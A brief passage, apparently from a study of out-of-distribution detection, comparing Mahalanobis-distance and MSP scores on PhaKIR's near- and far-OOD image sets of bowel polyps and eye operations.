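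Large differences from the training data don't guarantee good detection either. On PhaKIR's far-OOD sets, which show bowel polyps and eye operations, MD scores 51.5, far below its 76.5 on the near-OOD sets. That is little better than chance, but still 19 points above MSP, which scores 32.5 on the same far-OOD images.
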